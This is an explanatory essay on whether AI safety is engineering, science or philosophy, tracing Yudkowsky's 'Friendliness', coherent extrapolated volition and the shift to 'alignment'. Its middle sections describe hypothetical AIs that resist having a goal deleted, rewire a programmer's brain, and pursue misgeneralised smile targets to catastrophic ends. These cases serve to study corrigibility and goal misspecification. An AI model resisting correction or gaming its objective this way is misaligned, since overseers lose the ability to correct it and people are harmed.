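# Is AI safety engineering, science or philosophy? The question and the early idea of "Friendliness"

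## What separates engineering, science and philosophy here

AI safety is the field that studies how to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. It includes work on bias and privacy, tests of systems now in use, proposals for regulation, and theoretical writing about machines far more capable than any human. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that researchers have no consensus on what makes a project part of the field, although grantmakers now fund it as a separate area and its leaders have growing influence with policymakers.

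Researchers have long disagreed about what kind of work AI safety is. Some see a safe AI as something to design, and some of them would borrow the methods that already keep aircraft and reactors safe. Others want experiments first, because nobody can yet predict from the design of today's systems how they will behave. Others think the hard part is philosophical, because nobody has said what a very powerful machine ought to do and no amount of testing will reveal it. Some people doubt that the problem has a solution.

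The argument began around a small organisation, the Singularity Institute, and its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2001 the Institute proposed that people could design a powerful AI to be safe. It used the term "Friendliness" for the property they should aim for, meaning the benevolent behaviour and outcomes that the designers want from the machine. The Institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of such AI ever since, most recently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book with his colleague Nate Soares.

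Some terms from those years are still in use. An AI's *goal system* determines which outcomes it pursues and how it chooses actions to reach them. A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The Institute's writers expected one to arrive by *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves its own design, the improved version is better at designing, and the process repeats. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the idea to I. J. Good, who in 1965 called the result an "intelligence explosion", and they describe the Institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from one. A flaw in the goal system would matter a great deal because each version might pass it on to a more powerful successor. *Alignment*, the word that has largely replaced "Friendliness", means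 making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its designers or humanity intend, and much of the disagreement is over whose intentions those should be.

### Aims, evidence and stopping points

Engineers set out to make something that meets a specification, which states the job it must do. Careful engineers also leave a margin. If a bridge must carry a hundred tonnes, they design it to carry well over that, because materials, loads and calculations all vary. Engineers accept as evidence anything that bears on whether the thing will do its job, such as calculations, tests of parts and records of earlier designs. They have finished when it meets its specification with that margin, even if nobody can fully explain why it works.

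Scientists want to explain things. In *What Engineers Know*, the philosopher Pitt (2001) gives the example of a hard tabletop, which a physicist explains by appealing to much smaller objects and the forces that hold them together. Such an explanation is supported by surviving tests it could have failed, but it is always provisional, because a later theory may replace it. Pitt even concludes that engineering knowledge is more reliable than scientific knowledge. Scientists discard a theory that turns out to be fundamentally flawed, while engineers can use a good handbook of stress calculations anywhere, provided they allow for the circumstances. That proviso matters because a handbook is dependable for materials and conditions that somebody has already measured, and a new kind of machine may fall outside them.

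Philosophers work on questions for which people do not yet agree what an answer would look like. Their evidence is arguments and test cases, especially cases where a proposed definition implies a verdict its own author cannot accept. They have finished with a question when its meaning is clear and people know what would answer it, and the question then often stops being part of philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, modern science began this way in the seventeenth century, when Galileo, Huygens and Newton answered questions that philosophers had worked on since antiquity.

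Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own paper is a small example of the method. They go beyond surveying how people use the phrase "AI safety" and ask which concept would be best to have. They judge the candidates against two purposes: the concept should explain what the field's standard research programmes have in common, and it should help to reduce harm. Philosophers call this "conceptual engineering", although it produces no artefact. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt also uses "engineering" in a different sense, for empirical work on existing systems, much of which would count as science on the definitions above.

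Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, drew a sharp line between science and engineering in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), saying that scientists deal with how things are and engineers with how they ought to be. The philosopher Mario Bunge called technology applied science, in a qualified sense. He separated theories about the object an engineer acts on, which come largely from science, from theories about the action itself, which arise in applied research but still rely on scientific method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two views as compatible, and they are, because Simon was describing engineers' goals and Bunge their methods. One experiment on an AI system can therefore serve both an engineer and a scientist, though they will disagree about whether its result is enough.

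Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, gave the fullest account of what engineers know that scientists do not. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), he described design as a loop in which the engineer sketches a layout, checks by analysis or test whether it does the job, and changes it if it does not, usually several times. The work is also divided into levels, from the whole aircraft to the wing to the wing's cross-section, and decisions at one level force changes at others. The top level is what Vincenti called project definition, the translation of a "usually ill-defined military or commercial requirement" into a concrete technical problem. Pitt notes that this task gives engineers a fixed starting point, whereas no theory determines what a scientist should investigate first. Engineers routinely make this translation for aircraft, but people in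 AI safety disagree about whether anyone can make it for a requirement like "be good for humanity".

Vincenti also insisted that working devices usually come before the theory that explains them. In *What Engineers Know*, an interview in Invention & Technology, he said that one has to look hard for counterexamples. Thermodynamics began as an attempt to explain and calculate the performance of steam engines that people had already built. Vincenti was still developing the theory of transonic flow, in which air moves partly below and partly above the speed of sound, after an aircraft had broken the sound barrier.

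Vincenti's most detailed case is the Britannia Bridge, which had to carry a railway across the Menai Strait in Wales in the late 1840s. Engineers thought a suspension bridge too flexible for trains, and an arch would have blocked the masts of Royal Navy ships. Robert Stephenson proposed a new design in which trains would run through a pair of enormous iron box beams with unsupported spans of 450 feet. He and his colleagues had no theory of such beams, so they ran tests, discovered that the main danger was buckling in the upper part of the beam, and used that finding to guide their work. Vincenti called this procedure "blind variation and selective retention", a phrase he borrowed from a psychologist, because the engineers chose sensibly what to try but could not foresee the outcome. Builders hardly ever used the bridge design again, but what the team learned about thin metal walls was later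 applied to cranes, ships' hulls and eventually aeroplanes.

These cases refute one simple objection to an engineering approach, that nobody can build a safe AI before there is a theory of intelligence. They don't support a stronger conclusion, because Stephenson's team had advantages that AI safety engineers may lack. The team could test a beam until it buckled and then try another, and everyone involved agreed on the bridge's purpose.

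### An AI trained to make people smile

One example has recurred in AI safety for more than twenty years. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, with positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) objected to such schemes on the grounds that an AI trained to make humans smile may end up with a goal it can satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

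He set out the reasoning four years later in the essay *Magical Categories*. If the training pictures contain three smiles, marked "yes", and an assortment of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, marked "no", the rule "smiling human faces" fits those labels. So does a rule that also admits a molecule-sized smiley face, because no such object was among the pictures. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images, and 2^(2^65536) ways of sorting them into "yes" and "no". Any training set that people could assemble fits an immense number of these sortings. The machine adopts one of them based on how it generalises, but the correct one depends on what people want, which the pictures do not specify.

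Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a story that he admitted might be a legend. Researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it succeeded even on photographs they had held back for testing. It then failed when the army tried it. All the photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead of recognizing tanks.

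In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) dismissed the smiley-face version as absurd, accusing Yudkowsky of assuming an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face. He added that even simple networks can learn that difference. He is right about recognition, and *Magical Categories* concedes that telling two images apart is trivial. But Yudkowsky answered that a machine can detect the difference between a face and a drawing and still count both as smiles, if nothing in its training made the difference matter. His better argument, which Hibbard's objection does not address, assumes that the machine has a perfect concept of a human smile. He wrote that such a machine will behave well while it is weak, because pleasing people is then its only way of producing smiles, but once it is powerful enough, it can fix human faces into a permanent grin.

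A safety engineer would first ask which document this machine violated. If the specification said "maximise detected smiles", the machine met it, and the fault lies in the requirement. If the specification said "human smiles" and the detector accepted drawings, the fault lies in verification, because nobody tested the detector under the machine's operating conditions. Either way, the engineer would then follow the familiar steps of listing the hazards, estimating how likely each is, and reducing the total risk, for instance by restricting what the machine can do or by screening out inputs unlike those in its training. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that a good deal of current research already fits under hazard analysis, namely studies of *reward misspecification*, where the reward measures the wrong thing, and of *goal misgeneralisation*, where a system acquires a goal that matched the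 intended one in training but differs from it afterwards.

Going straight to repairs is a problem because a repair can have the same flaw as the original plan. In 2004 Hibbard amended his plan so that expressions of human agreement would correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful machine would then mass-produce whatever it classified as a person agreeing.

A scientist would want to know why the system generalised in one direction when the data allowed countless others. She would look for the cause before attempting a repair, and might publish her findings with the system still broken. Perhaps the detector responds to the curve of a mouth and ignores the rest of the face. She could test this by showing it curves without faces, and faces whose smile lies mostly in the eyes. The army's researchers could have tested their detector in a similar way, just by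 photographing some tanks in sunshine. She would also retrain the system on different pictures to see whether the outcome changed, and examine its internal computations, a line of research called *interpretability*. She hopes to find an explanation that predicts what other systems will learn, including ones nobody has trained yet.

Neither of them has asked what the smiles were for. Hibbard wanted them as a sign of happiness, but a drug could produce smiles, and perhaps even happiness, in people whose lives were going badly. A philosopher would say that the designers had substituted a sign for something they had never defined, and would test definitions against awkward cases. New technology keeps creating such cases. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support became the subject of a public dispute. Pictures of living and dead people labelled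 in ancient Greece could not have taught a machine whether ending her life support was murder, because the labellers would never have had to think about the considerations involved.

According to Hibbard, Yudkowsky had classed the smiley faces as a "technical failure". But the argument of *Magical Categories* ultimately rests on human preferences, and Yudkowsky there describes the real problem as communicating to a machine the boundary of a word like "good" when people themselves have not imagined most of the borderline cases. This problem includes the philosophical question of where the boundary lies and the scientific question of what the machine has learned. An engineer needs some answer to both before writing a better requirement, or else has to find a design that is safe without one.

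### What the label decides

A laboratory that has such a machine and money for a few new posts must choose among these readings. If its managers see an engineering fault, they will recruit people who have certified aircraft or medical devices, pay for testing, and release the system once it passes by a comfortable margin. If they see a gap in scientific understanding, they will treat the same test results as a description of past behaviour and fund experiments that could explain it. If the fault lies in the goal itself, both programmes could succeed and still deliver a reliable, well-understood machine that does the wrong thing.

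Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a discipline affect what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge each other's research and whom politicians call as experts. Their evidence comes from the sociology of academic disciplines, not from a count of jobs or grants, so it shows what kind of effect boundaries have but not how large it is. They say that if AI safety were labeled engineering and membership required engineering methods, the field would exclude theoretical arguments about why capable machines might seek power, attempts to estimate the probability of catastrophe, conceptual work on what alignment means, and proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them.

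Their own remedy is to define AI safety by purpose alone, so that it includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Engineers, scientists and philosophers could then all apply for the same funding, but the funder would still have to decide whose judgment to accept about whether the work on the smiling machine is finished.

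## What "Friendliness" meant

To decide whether the work on a machine like Hibbard's is finished, people need a description of the finished machine. Yudkowsky (2001) tried to give one in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length work that the Singularity Institute published in June 2001 as background to its guidelines for AI development. His description has two parts that are easy to confuse. The first is a loose account of good behaviour that any reader would recognise, and the second is a procedure by which a machine could find out what good behaviour is.

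### A name for behaviour

Yudkowsky's glossary entry first defines Friendliness intuitively, as the actions, behaviour and outcomes that a human would see as benevolent rather than malevolent, nice rather than malicious, and good rather than evil. A Friendly AI does what you ask as long as nobody else gets hurt, or as long as you are asking it to alter something of your own. It does not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, or violate anyone's personal environment. Because the definition rules out only involuntary pain, a Friendly AI may cause pain that someone has agreed to, for instance in an operation.

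"Friendly AI" has three senses in the same glossary. It can mean the field that studies how to produce such behaviour, an AI designed to be Friendly, or an AI that is Friendly at the moment. The second and third senses don't always apply together, since an AI designed to be Friendly may turn out not to be, and one whose makers never considered the matter may behave well for a while. Yudkowsky uses a separate word, "Friendship", for all the systems, goals and architecture that designers put in to produce Friendliness. Friendship can have faults like any other software. When a mistake leads an otherwise Friendly AI to do something unFriendly, he calls it a "failure of Friendliness".

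Yudkowsky wrote that "Friendliness" referred only to outward behaviour that a human would roughly call friendly, and did not imply any particular internal design, such as a copy of the human friendship instincts. He would have accepted even a machine that always picks the first option in alphabetical order, if it somehow behaved in a Friendly way and kept doing so while it rewrote its own code. He didn't expect to find one, because as far as anyone knows a mind can act coherently only by modelling the world and predicting the results of its actions. Designers therefore have to care about what goes on inside the machine, but only because that produces the results.

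Yudkowsky kept human instincts out of the definition because he thought an AI would not have them by default. According to a summary of his argument on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, retaliation is a complex mental mechanism that evolution gave to humans and some other animals, and a young AI would lack it unless someone programmed it in. People tend to overlook this and imagine an AI as a human in disguise, who resents orders and hits back when attacked. Yudkowsky even refused to call an AI "he" or "she", since either pronoun would credit it with mental equipment it did not have, and wrote "ve" instead. By the same reasoning, machines don't inherit affection or pity, so somebody has to supply whatever makes them behave well.

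His definition covers every AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world in pursuit of goals, with no upper limit on how advanced it is. A method therefore fails if it works only while the AI is fairly stupid or believes something false.

Yudkowsky admitted that twenty futurists would give twenty different answers about which behaviour was Friendly. He argued that they disagree partly because they imagine the AI doing different jobs. One futurist pictures an AI that runs a city's traffic system and another pictures one that manages all the matter in the solar system, but a perfectly Friendly AI would do whatever was Friendly in the job it had. Other disagreements depend on facts. He imagined a planet whose politicians fight over which side of the road people should drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents, and each believes its own side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would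 find out which side was safer and send the cars there. He conceded that he could not think of an interesting issue that people had argued entirely as a question of fact.

The hard cases are those that knowing the facts does not settle. Yudkowsky mentions a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient, at the patient's explicit and informed request, and asks whether the doctor is unfriendly. He does not answer there, but a few pages later he adopts a working assumption, "volition-based Friendliness", that implies an answer. Under this assumption, an AI should not inflict on people what they don't want, and it should try to fulfil their requests. He thought it possible that nothing else mattered. Death would then be bad only insofar as somebody did not want to die, and very probably nobody should interfere with a person who chose it.

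Yudkowsky saw that the assumption leads to hard cases. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, nobody can intervene in a citizen's mind without consent, so a citizen who goes mad may spend many thousands of years in pain, too damaged to authorise help or even to choose death. Yudkowsky copied out the passage and inserted questions about when a mind counts as self-aware, what counts as intervening without consent, and why the citizen had not authorised help in advance. He classed such questions as the "fine detail" of Friendliness.

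### Content, acquisition and structure

He could treat them as detail because he had divided the problem into three parts. *Content* is the problem of building an AI that makes a certain decision correctly, such as the one about the dying patient. *Acquisition* is the problem of building an AI that can learn to make such decisions, and *structure* is the problem of building one that wants to learn. He wrote that theorising about content was great fun but worse than useless without a theory of acquisition and structure.

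Only structure seemed to him unique to Friendly AI. He suspected that acquisition was harder in absolute terms, but he expected AI researchers to solve it anyway, because every AI project has to get skills and beliefs into a machine, and a machine clever enough to need Friendliness must already be good at learning. They would have no such reason to build in a wish to learn Friendliness. A machine with a false belief about bridges has a motive to correct it when its bridges fall down, but a machine with a wrong goal has no motive to correct the goal, since its plans are going well by its own standards.

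Yudkowsky illustrated the logic with a machine that has three ultimate goals, or "supergoals". The programmers decide that the third was a mistake and try to delete it. The machine predicts that its future self will pursue all three goals if it stops the programmers, but only two if it doesn't. It judges both futures by its current goals, which still include the third, so it would stop the programmers even without malice or an instinct for self-preservation.

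An obvious fix is to give the machine the further goal of satisfying its programmers, and he showed how this could go wrong in a series of short dialogues. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. When he protests, it points out that changing its goals would lead to fewer copies. The next version aims to satisfy him with its goal system, so it proposes to rewire his brain so that anything will satisfy him. After another redesign, it agrees to revise its goals, but it has already transformed the Midwest during the conversation. The AI that finally behaves well has still misunderstood the instruction, but it remembers having been wrong before. It judges that a ten-second delay is less bad than obliterating the Midwest by mistake, so it asks first.

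To get that behaviour, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should hold hypotheses about Friendliness instead of a fixed definition, an approach he called "external reference semantics". Friendliness is then something outside the machine that it has evidence about, just as the real sky is separate from the machine's picture of it. When a programmer tells it that an action is unFriendly, it learns something about Friendliness and has no fixed definition to defend. It also has a reason to ask the programmers questions. If it is 90 per cent sure of its description of Friendliness, and 90 per cent sure that a plan fits the description, it can be only 81 per cent sure that the plan is Friendly. More evidence would help it choose better, so it should object to anything that would stop it from getting more.

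His worked example concerns an action that an AI considers 90 per cent likely to be Friendly. The AI believes that programmers approve a Friendly action 80 per cent of the time and almost never condemn one. It believes they condemn an unFriendly action 90 per cent of the time and approve one by mistake 1 per cent of the time. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the action is Friendly and approved in 72,000, and unFriendly but approved in 100. The programmers' approval therefore raises the AI's estimate from 90 per cent to 72,000/72,100, or 99.86 per cent. If they condemn the action, the probability that it is unFriendly rises from 10 to 99.90 per cent. Even silence raises the estimate that the action is Friendly slightly, to 95.24 per cent, because programmers are more likely to remark on something bad.

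These figures all depend on what the AI believes about its programmers. If it came to think that, on some moral question, they were as likely to approve an unFriendly action as a Friendly one, their approval would leave its estimate at 90 per cent. Yudkowsky recognised that a young AI gets its confidence in the programmers from the programmers themselves, and that no assurance from them could remove a suspicion it had formed independently. He also warned that calling a number a probability does not make it one, and that unless the designers are very careful, the machine will end up pursuing whatever event raises the number.

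The scheme also has a more basic gap. A hypothesis must be about something, and if the programmers may be wrong, this one must be about more than their opinions.

### "The Actual Definition of Friendliness"

Yudkowsky tried to fill the gap in a section with that title. He relied on what he called *shapers*, the principles and habits of thought, such as a preference for consistency or a dislike of circular arguments, that people use to choose between moral beliefs. The AI would learn its programmers' shapers and then use the whole set to judge each shaper, discarding whatever looked like an error or an accident. He called this "renormalization" and thought that human philosophers do something similar when they revise their views.

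He wanted the result to be the same whoever the programmers were. To explain how this could work, he described a person as having three layers. The bottom layer is the mental equipment that nearly all humans share. The middle layer consists of quantities that vary along a bell curve, such as the strength of an emotion. The top layer is personality, including everything the person has come to believe. He thought the AI's philosophy should ultimately rest on the two lower layers and take nothing from the programmers' personalities.

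Even shared equipment varies a little, so he proposed to superimpose all of humanity and look for the centre of the resulting cloud. Selfish preferences should mostly cancel out, because each person's selfishness favours someone different, while altruistic preferences point the same way and reinforce one another. In his example, two children have a candy bar, and the boy wants all of it while the girl proposes an equal split. Three quarters for the boy is halfway between their proposals, but it would not be fair. Likewise, if 95 per cent of humanity see an equal split as fair, and the other 5 per cent each think it fairer to have the whole solar system to themselves, the 5 per cent have no effect on the outcome.

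The dissenters' wishes cancel in this example because they disagree with one another as much as with the majority. Many real minorities agree among themselves. People who think it is always wrong to end a patient's life want one rule for everybody, not exceptions for themselves, and their opponents want a different one. Superimposing the two groups would therefore leave a cloud with two centres. Yudkowsky doubted that anything in the personality layer would matter to the final outcome, but he was content to settle anything that did by majority vote.

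He did not require a single perfect answer either. A solution could leave some questions open as long as it was "sufficiently" convergent, which meant meeting three requirements. *Definitional feasibility* requires the solution to converge at least as far as human intuitions already do. *Navigational feasibility* requires it to be at least as good as any solution that would be developed by a living human, or by a human whose mind had been moved into a computer and had improved itself to superintelligence. It also requires any extra risk from using the AI to be small compared with the risk of planetary disaster from other causes, such as biological warfare. *Normative political feasibility* requires that what any individual could gain or lose from the questions left open be tiny compared with what everyone gains.

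In Yudkowsky's own test case, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that has gone unproved since 1859. The AI converts the solar system into computing hardware for the task, killing everyone. He guessed that at least 95 per cent of people would call this unFriendly, so a solution that left the matter open would fail the definitional requirement. It would also fail the navigational one, since few humans would do such a thing for a theorem, and the political one, since everybody would die. Yudkowsky noted that the case works as an objection only because everyone already knows that the behaviour is unfriendly. That makes it an easy case, because nobody has to discover that knowledge, although the designers still have to get it into a machine.

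The dying patient is a harder test because informed people have long disagreed about such patients. Definitional feasibility requires no more agreement than humans already have, so an AI passes whether it permits or forbids the injection. Navigational feasibility compares the AI's answer with the best one a human would give, but the two sides disagree about which answer that is.

The political requirement looks more promising. If a superintelligence can cure nearly every disease, few patients will ask to die, and each person will lose little from the AI's choice compared with what the cures are worth. But this requirement covers only what individuals themselves gain or lose. Opponents of assisted dying object to what doctors do to other people, and those who regard the injection as murder are unlikely to accept their own good health as compensation. Volition-based Friendliness leaves the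 choice to the patient, but one side rejects that principle. Yudkowsky described the theory behind his definition as recent and very tentative, and said he would not be surprised if it needed correction.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky substantially corrected his earlier account in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which treated Friendliness as the end and Friendly AI theory as the means. He compared describing the end to explaining why you want to fly to London, and describing the means to explaining a Boeing 747. He still considered defining Friendliness a matter of life and death, but no longer the main problem, and he ranked it second in difficulty among three subproblems. He also thought people enjoyed arguing about it far too much. On SL4, a mailing list where they did so, he announced that anyone who wanted to speculate about the resulting world would first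 have to donate to the Institute, either $10 for 48 hours of argument or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity.

He wrote that in 2001 he had "flinched away" from the question of content and taken refuge in structure. He thought this had helped, because it gave him a language for describing a solution.

The new proposal starts from the difference between what people decide and what they want. Fred faces two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction but fail to help him, because he wanted it only because he thought it held the diamond. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. Yudkowsky calls this second choice Fred's *volition*. Finding it requires *extrapolation* from the actual Fred to one who knows more.

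That extrapolation is small, since the two Freds differ by a single fact. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but he invented that reason and his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to be free of hatred one day. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder, because the man Fred wants to become would be horrified by it. Here the extrapolation changes Fred's character as well as what he knows.

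Yudkowsky gave three rough measures of how much to trust such a result. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. *Spread* is how unpredictable the volition is, and *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not offered one.

*Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, applies the idea to humanity as a whole. It is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had grown up further together, and it counts only where their wishes converge. The definition includes growing up together because people form their views by dealing with others, so extrapolating each person in isolation would go wrong.

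Coherence differs from a majority vote because a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. The AI would also need more agreement to steer towards a particular future than to prevent one. If our very distant future selves would probably attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand, Yudkowsky thought this a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop people destroying it. Before he finished the essay, he decided that rules like these might suit a world people would like to live in but did not belong in the starting procedure. He left both opinions in the text. The starting procedure was only supposed to work out what humanity would like to replace it with. If people turned out not to want their volitions acted on, the AI should replace itself with something they did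 want or shut down.

CEV abandoned the working assumption of 2001 that the individual's choice should come first. Yudkowsky described himself as a former libertarian who had once ruled out even the smallest touch without consent, but he was no longer sure of that rule. He now started with a collective volition because humanity could use it to give each individual the last word, whereas a machine that started by giving individuals the last word could never reverse that choice. He also worried that a machine that extrapolated only an infant's mind might turn the infant into something that was never human. A six-month-old has no plan to become an adult, since that expectation exists in its genes and its parents.

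Yudkowsky kept the aim of independence from the programmers but defended it with a different argument. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build a Friendly AI and afraid that their own mistakes could ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. They can't tell him to implement the Qur'an, because he would refuse. They need advice that could save even him from his errors, and once they find it, they ought to follow it themselves. Yudkowsky believed that this advice would be to extrapolate, and to include the whole world. The argument is good for people who admit that they may be fundamentally mistaken, as he stipulated these programmers do, but it gives nobody else a reason to agree.

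CEV treats the dying patient's case differently from the 2001 definition. Some of the dispute depends on facts, such as how often doctors misjudge a prognosis or how many patients ask to die because their families press them, and people who knew these facts might agree more. Yudkowsky expected people to agree more still if they thought more clearly and lost the impulses they disown. He also believed that goodwill adds up while hatreds cancel, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone. If people still disagreed, the AI was to leave the matter open. It might even conclude that humanity wants nothing coherent, in which case the designers must not force it to give an answer. Leaving the matter open is more honest than the majority vote of 2001, which always produces a winner, but it is not neutral, because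 a patient who asks for the injection and gets no decision has in effect been refused.

Christian Rovner, who sent Yudkowsky questions about the proposal, worried that four fifths of humanity might cohere around disenfranchising the remaining fifth. Yudkowsky replied that nothing in the procedure ruled this out. He refused to add a bill of rights because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong, and that writing one would amount to taking over the world. He was willing to consider a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop it but not change it.

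The Last Judge fits poorly with the rest of the theory. Yudkowsky was certain that even the best future would contain something that would horrify people today, much as life in 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. A Last Judge would have to tell a moral disaster from culture shock, using the same unimproved human judgment that CEV was meant to correct.

### Other uses of the word

Other people took up the term and narrowed its scope. LessWrong Wiki's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, written by members of the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, defines a Friendly AI as a superintelligence that produces good outcomes. The 2001 definition covered any AI that could plan in the real world, but the wiki leaves weaker machines mostly to "machine ethics". It uses "Proto-Friendly AI" for a machine that is dangerous now but on course to become Friendly. It capitalizes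 "Friendly" because such an AI need not be personable, fun to spend time with, or even sentient.

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it was crucial to give a superintelligence "human-friendly" motivations. He thought that such a machine might surpass people in moral reasoning as in everything else, but that its designers would still have to choose its original motives. Bostrom was describing the machine's motives, whereas Yudkowsky's definition of Friendliness concerned its behavior. A well-meaning machine may do harm out of ignorance, and the alphabetical machine would have been Friendly without meaning well. In a superintelligence, which would seldom be ignorant, friendly motives and friendly behavior should usually go together.

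In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, Wei Dai (2013) used the word for a much larger problem. He thought that anyone building a Friendly AI would face open questions from essentially every major area of philosophy, and he described three ways to deal with them. The builders could solve all the questions in advance and program in the answers ("normative AI"). They could have the machine consult the minds of human philosophers without anyone understanding how philosophers do philosophy ("black-box metaphilosophical AI"). Or they could understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm (the "white-box" version). He allowed that a real design might mix the three.

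Yudkowsky's proposals seem to mix the black-box and white-box approaches. The AI in his 2001 proposal begins by asking its programmers for verdicts, as in the black-box approach, and then tries to work out the principles behind them, which is closer to the white-box one. CEV relies on predicting what human minds would conclude, but someone must first define "knew more" and "thought faster" precisely enough for a machine to use, which requires settling some philosophical questions.

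In 2021 the philosophers Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson returned to the everyday sense of "friendly", which Yudkowsky had taken care to exclude in 2001. They started from Aristotle's account of friendship and had in mind the social machines of the near future, not a superintelligence. True friendship requires each party to care about the other, which such machines can't do, so they recommended machines that imitate enough aspects of friendship to be good for their users. They also worried that constant dealings with a submissive machine would harm its user's character. An AI could meet their standard by being good company, and a reader who saw both uses of "friendly" together could easily assume they concerned the same subject.

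### From "Friendliness" to "alignment"

People close to MIRI were still using the older term "Friendly AI", or "FAI", in the autumn of 2013. In the transcript *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), published by Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors on where to give, asked whether MIRI should concentrate on building its own FAI or on research that anyone could use. But some people thought "Friendliness" sounded silly. One alternative was "safe AI", but a designer can make a machine safe just by keeping it weak, and then nobody gets the benefits. Others suggested "optimal AI", "human-optimal AI" and "normative AI", none of which caught on. At the end of 2014 MIRI published a technical agenda titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and "alignment" gradually became the usual term.

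"Friendly" means that a machine is good, while "aligned" means only that it matches somebody's intentions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky invented a man called Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. A machine that obtained the world for Dennis, exactly as he wished, would be perfectly aligned with him. But it would not be Friendly under any of Yudkowsky's definitions, because Yudkowsky had tried from the beginning to make the outcome independent of who programmed the machine.

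The newer word therefore lets researchers separate whether a machine is doing what Dennis intends from whether Dennis ought to get what he intends. They can study the first question in ordinary systems without first working out what is good. The separation is useful, but it makes the second question easy to leave out. A company that reports progress on alignment may have made its product more obedient to the company without making it better for anyone else.

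People also use "alignment" for both the property of the machine and the work of producing it, which Yudkowsky had carefully distinguished as Friendliness and Friendship. His idea of structure has lasted better than his name for it. Researchers now call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it, and they still have to explain, as he did with the three supergoals, why a machine with fixed goals would not let them.

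## The case that safe AI is a design problem

A machine with fixed goals will resist correction, and in 2001 Yudkowsky proposed building a machine with different goals. He thought this was possible because he believed an AI has only the motives its makers give it, on purpose or by mistake. The *design view* starts from that belief. It adds that resentment, selfishness and similar human traits evolved, so they will not appear in a machine by themselves, and that outside constraints cannot control an unwilling superintelligence. On this view, safety must therefore come from the goal system, which designers have to get right before the machine becomes powerful. Yudkowsky and colleagues later described the Institute's main approach similarly, as promoting AI whose benevolent motives stay stable while it improves itself.

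### Where a machine's motives come from

Yudkowsky took the first two steps of his argument from evolutionary biology and used retaliation as his main example. He thought an instinct with so many cooperating parts was no more likely to appear in source code by accident than a pizza is to grow on a palm tree.

He asked what a young AI would do if someone punched it. It might conclude only that a fist had hit its nose and that it should stand somewhere else next time. With more experience of people, it might ask whether the punch was necessary and whether it should sometimes punch itself. Before it could think of hitting back, it would have to work out that the attacker meant to harm it, that they were opponents, as in chess, and that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Even then, hitting back would usually be a bad plan, because a crowd that sees a machine punch a human will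 want the machine destroyed.

Yudkowsky made the same argument about selfishness. Human goals centre on the person who has them because natural selection works mainly on individuals. He argued that evolution adds this self-centredness to a mind, so an AI without it has nothing to suppress. He explained self-deception in a similar way. Suppose four equally able people want to lead a tribe of hunter-gatherers. One admits that he wants the perks, and nobody supports him. Another honestly promises to do as well as anyone else, which is a weak promise. A third lies about how well she would do, but her neighbours have evolved to detect lies. The last wins because he sincerely overestimates himself. Over many generations, such contests would favour people who honestly believe they seek power for everyone's good. Yudkowsky wrote that a machine with no such ancestors is as likely to bias its beliefs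 in favour of a tadpole in a puddle as in favour of itself.

People kept telling Yudkowsky that a clever machine would find retaliation useful and give itself the instinct. He replied that a machine doesn't need an instinct to retaliate, because it can do so whenever that serves its goals. Humans need one because their neurons fire only about 200 times a second, which is too slow to work out a policy in the middle of a fight. A machine running at two billion steps a second would cut its response time by perhaps 1 per cent if it adopted the instinct, but it would sometimes retaliate when this damaged its existing goals.

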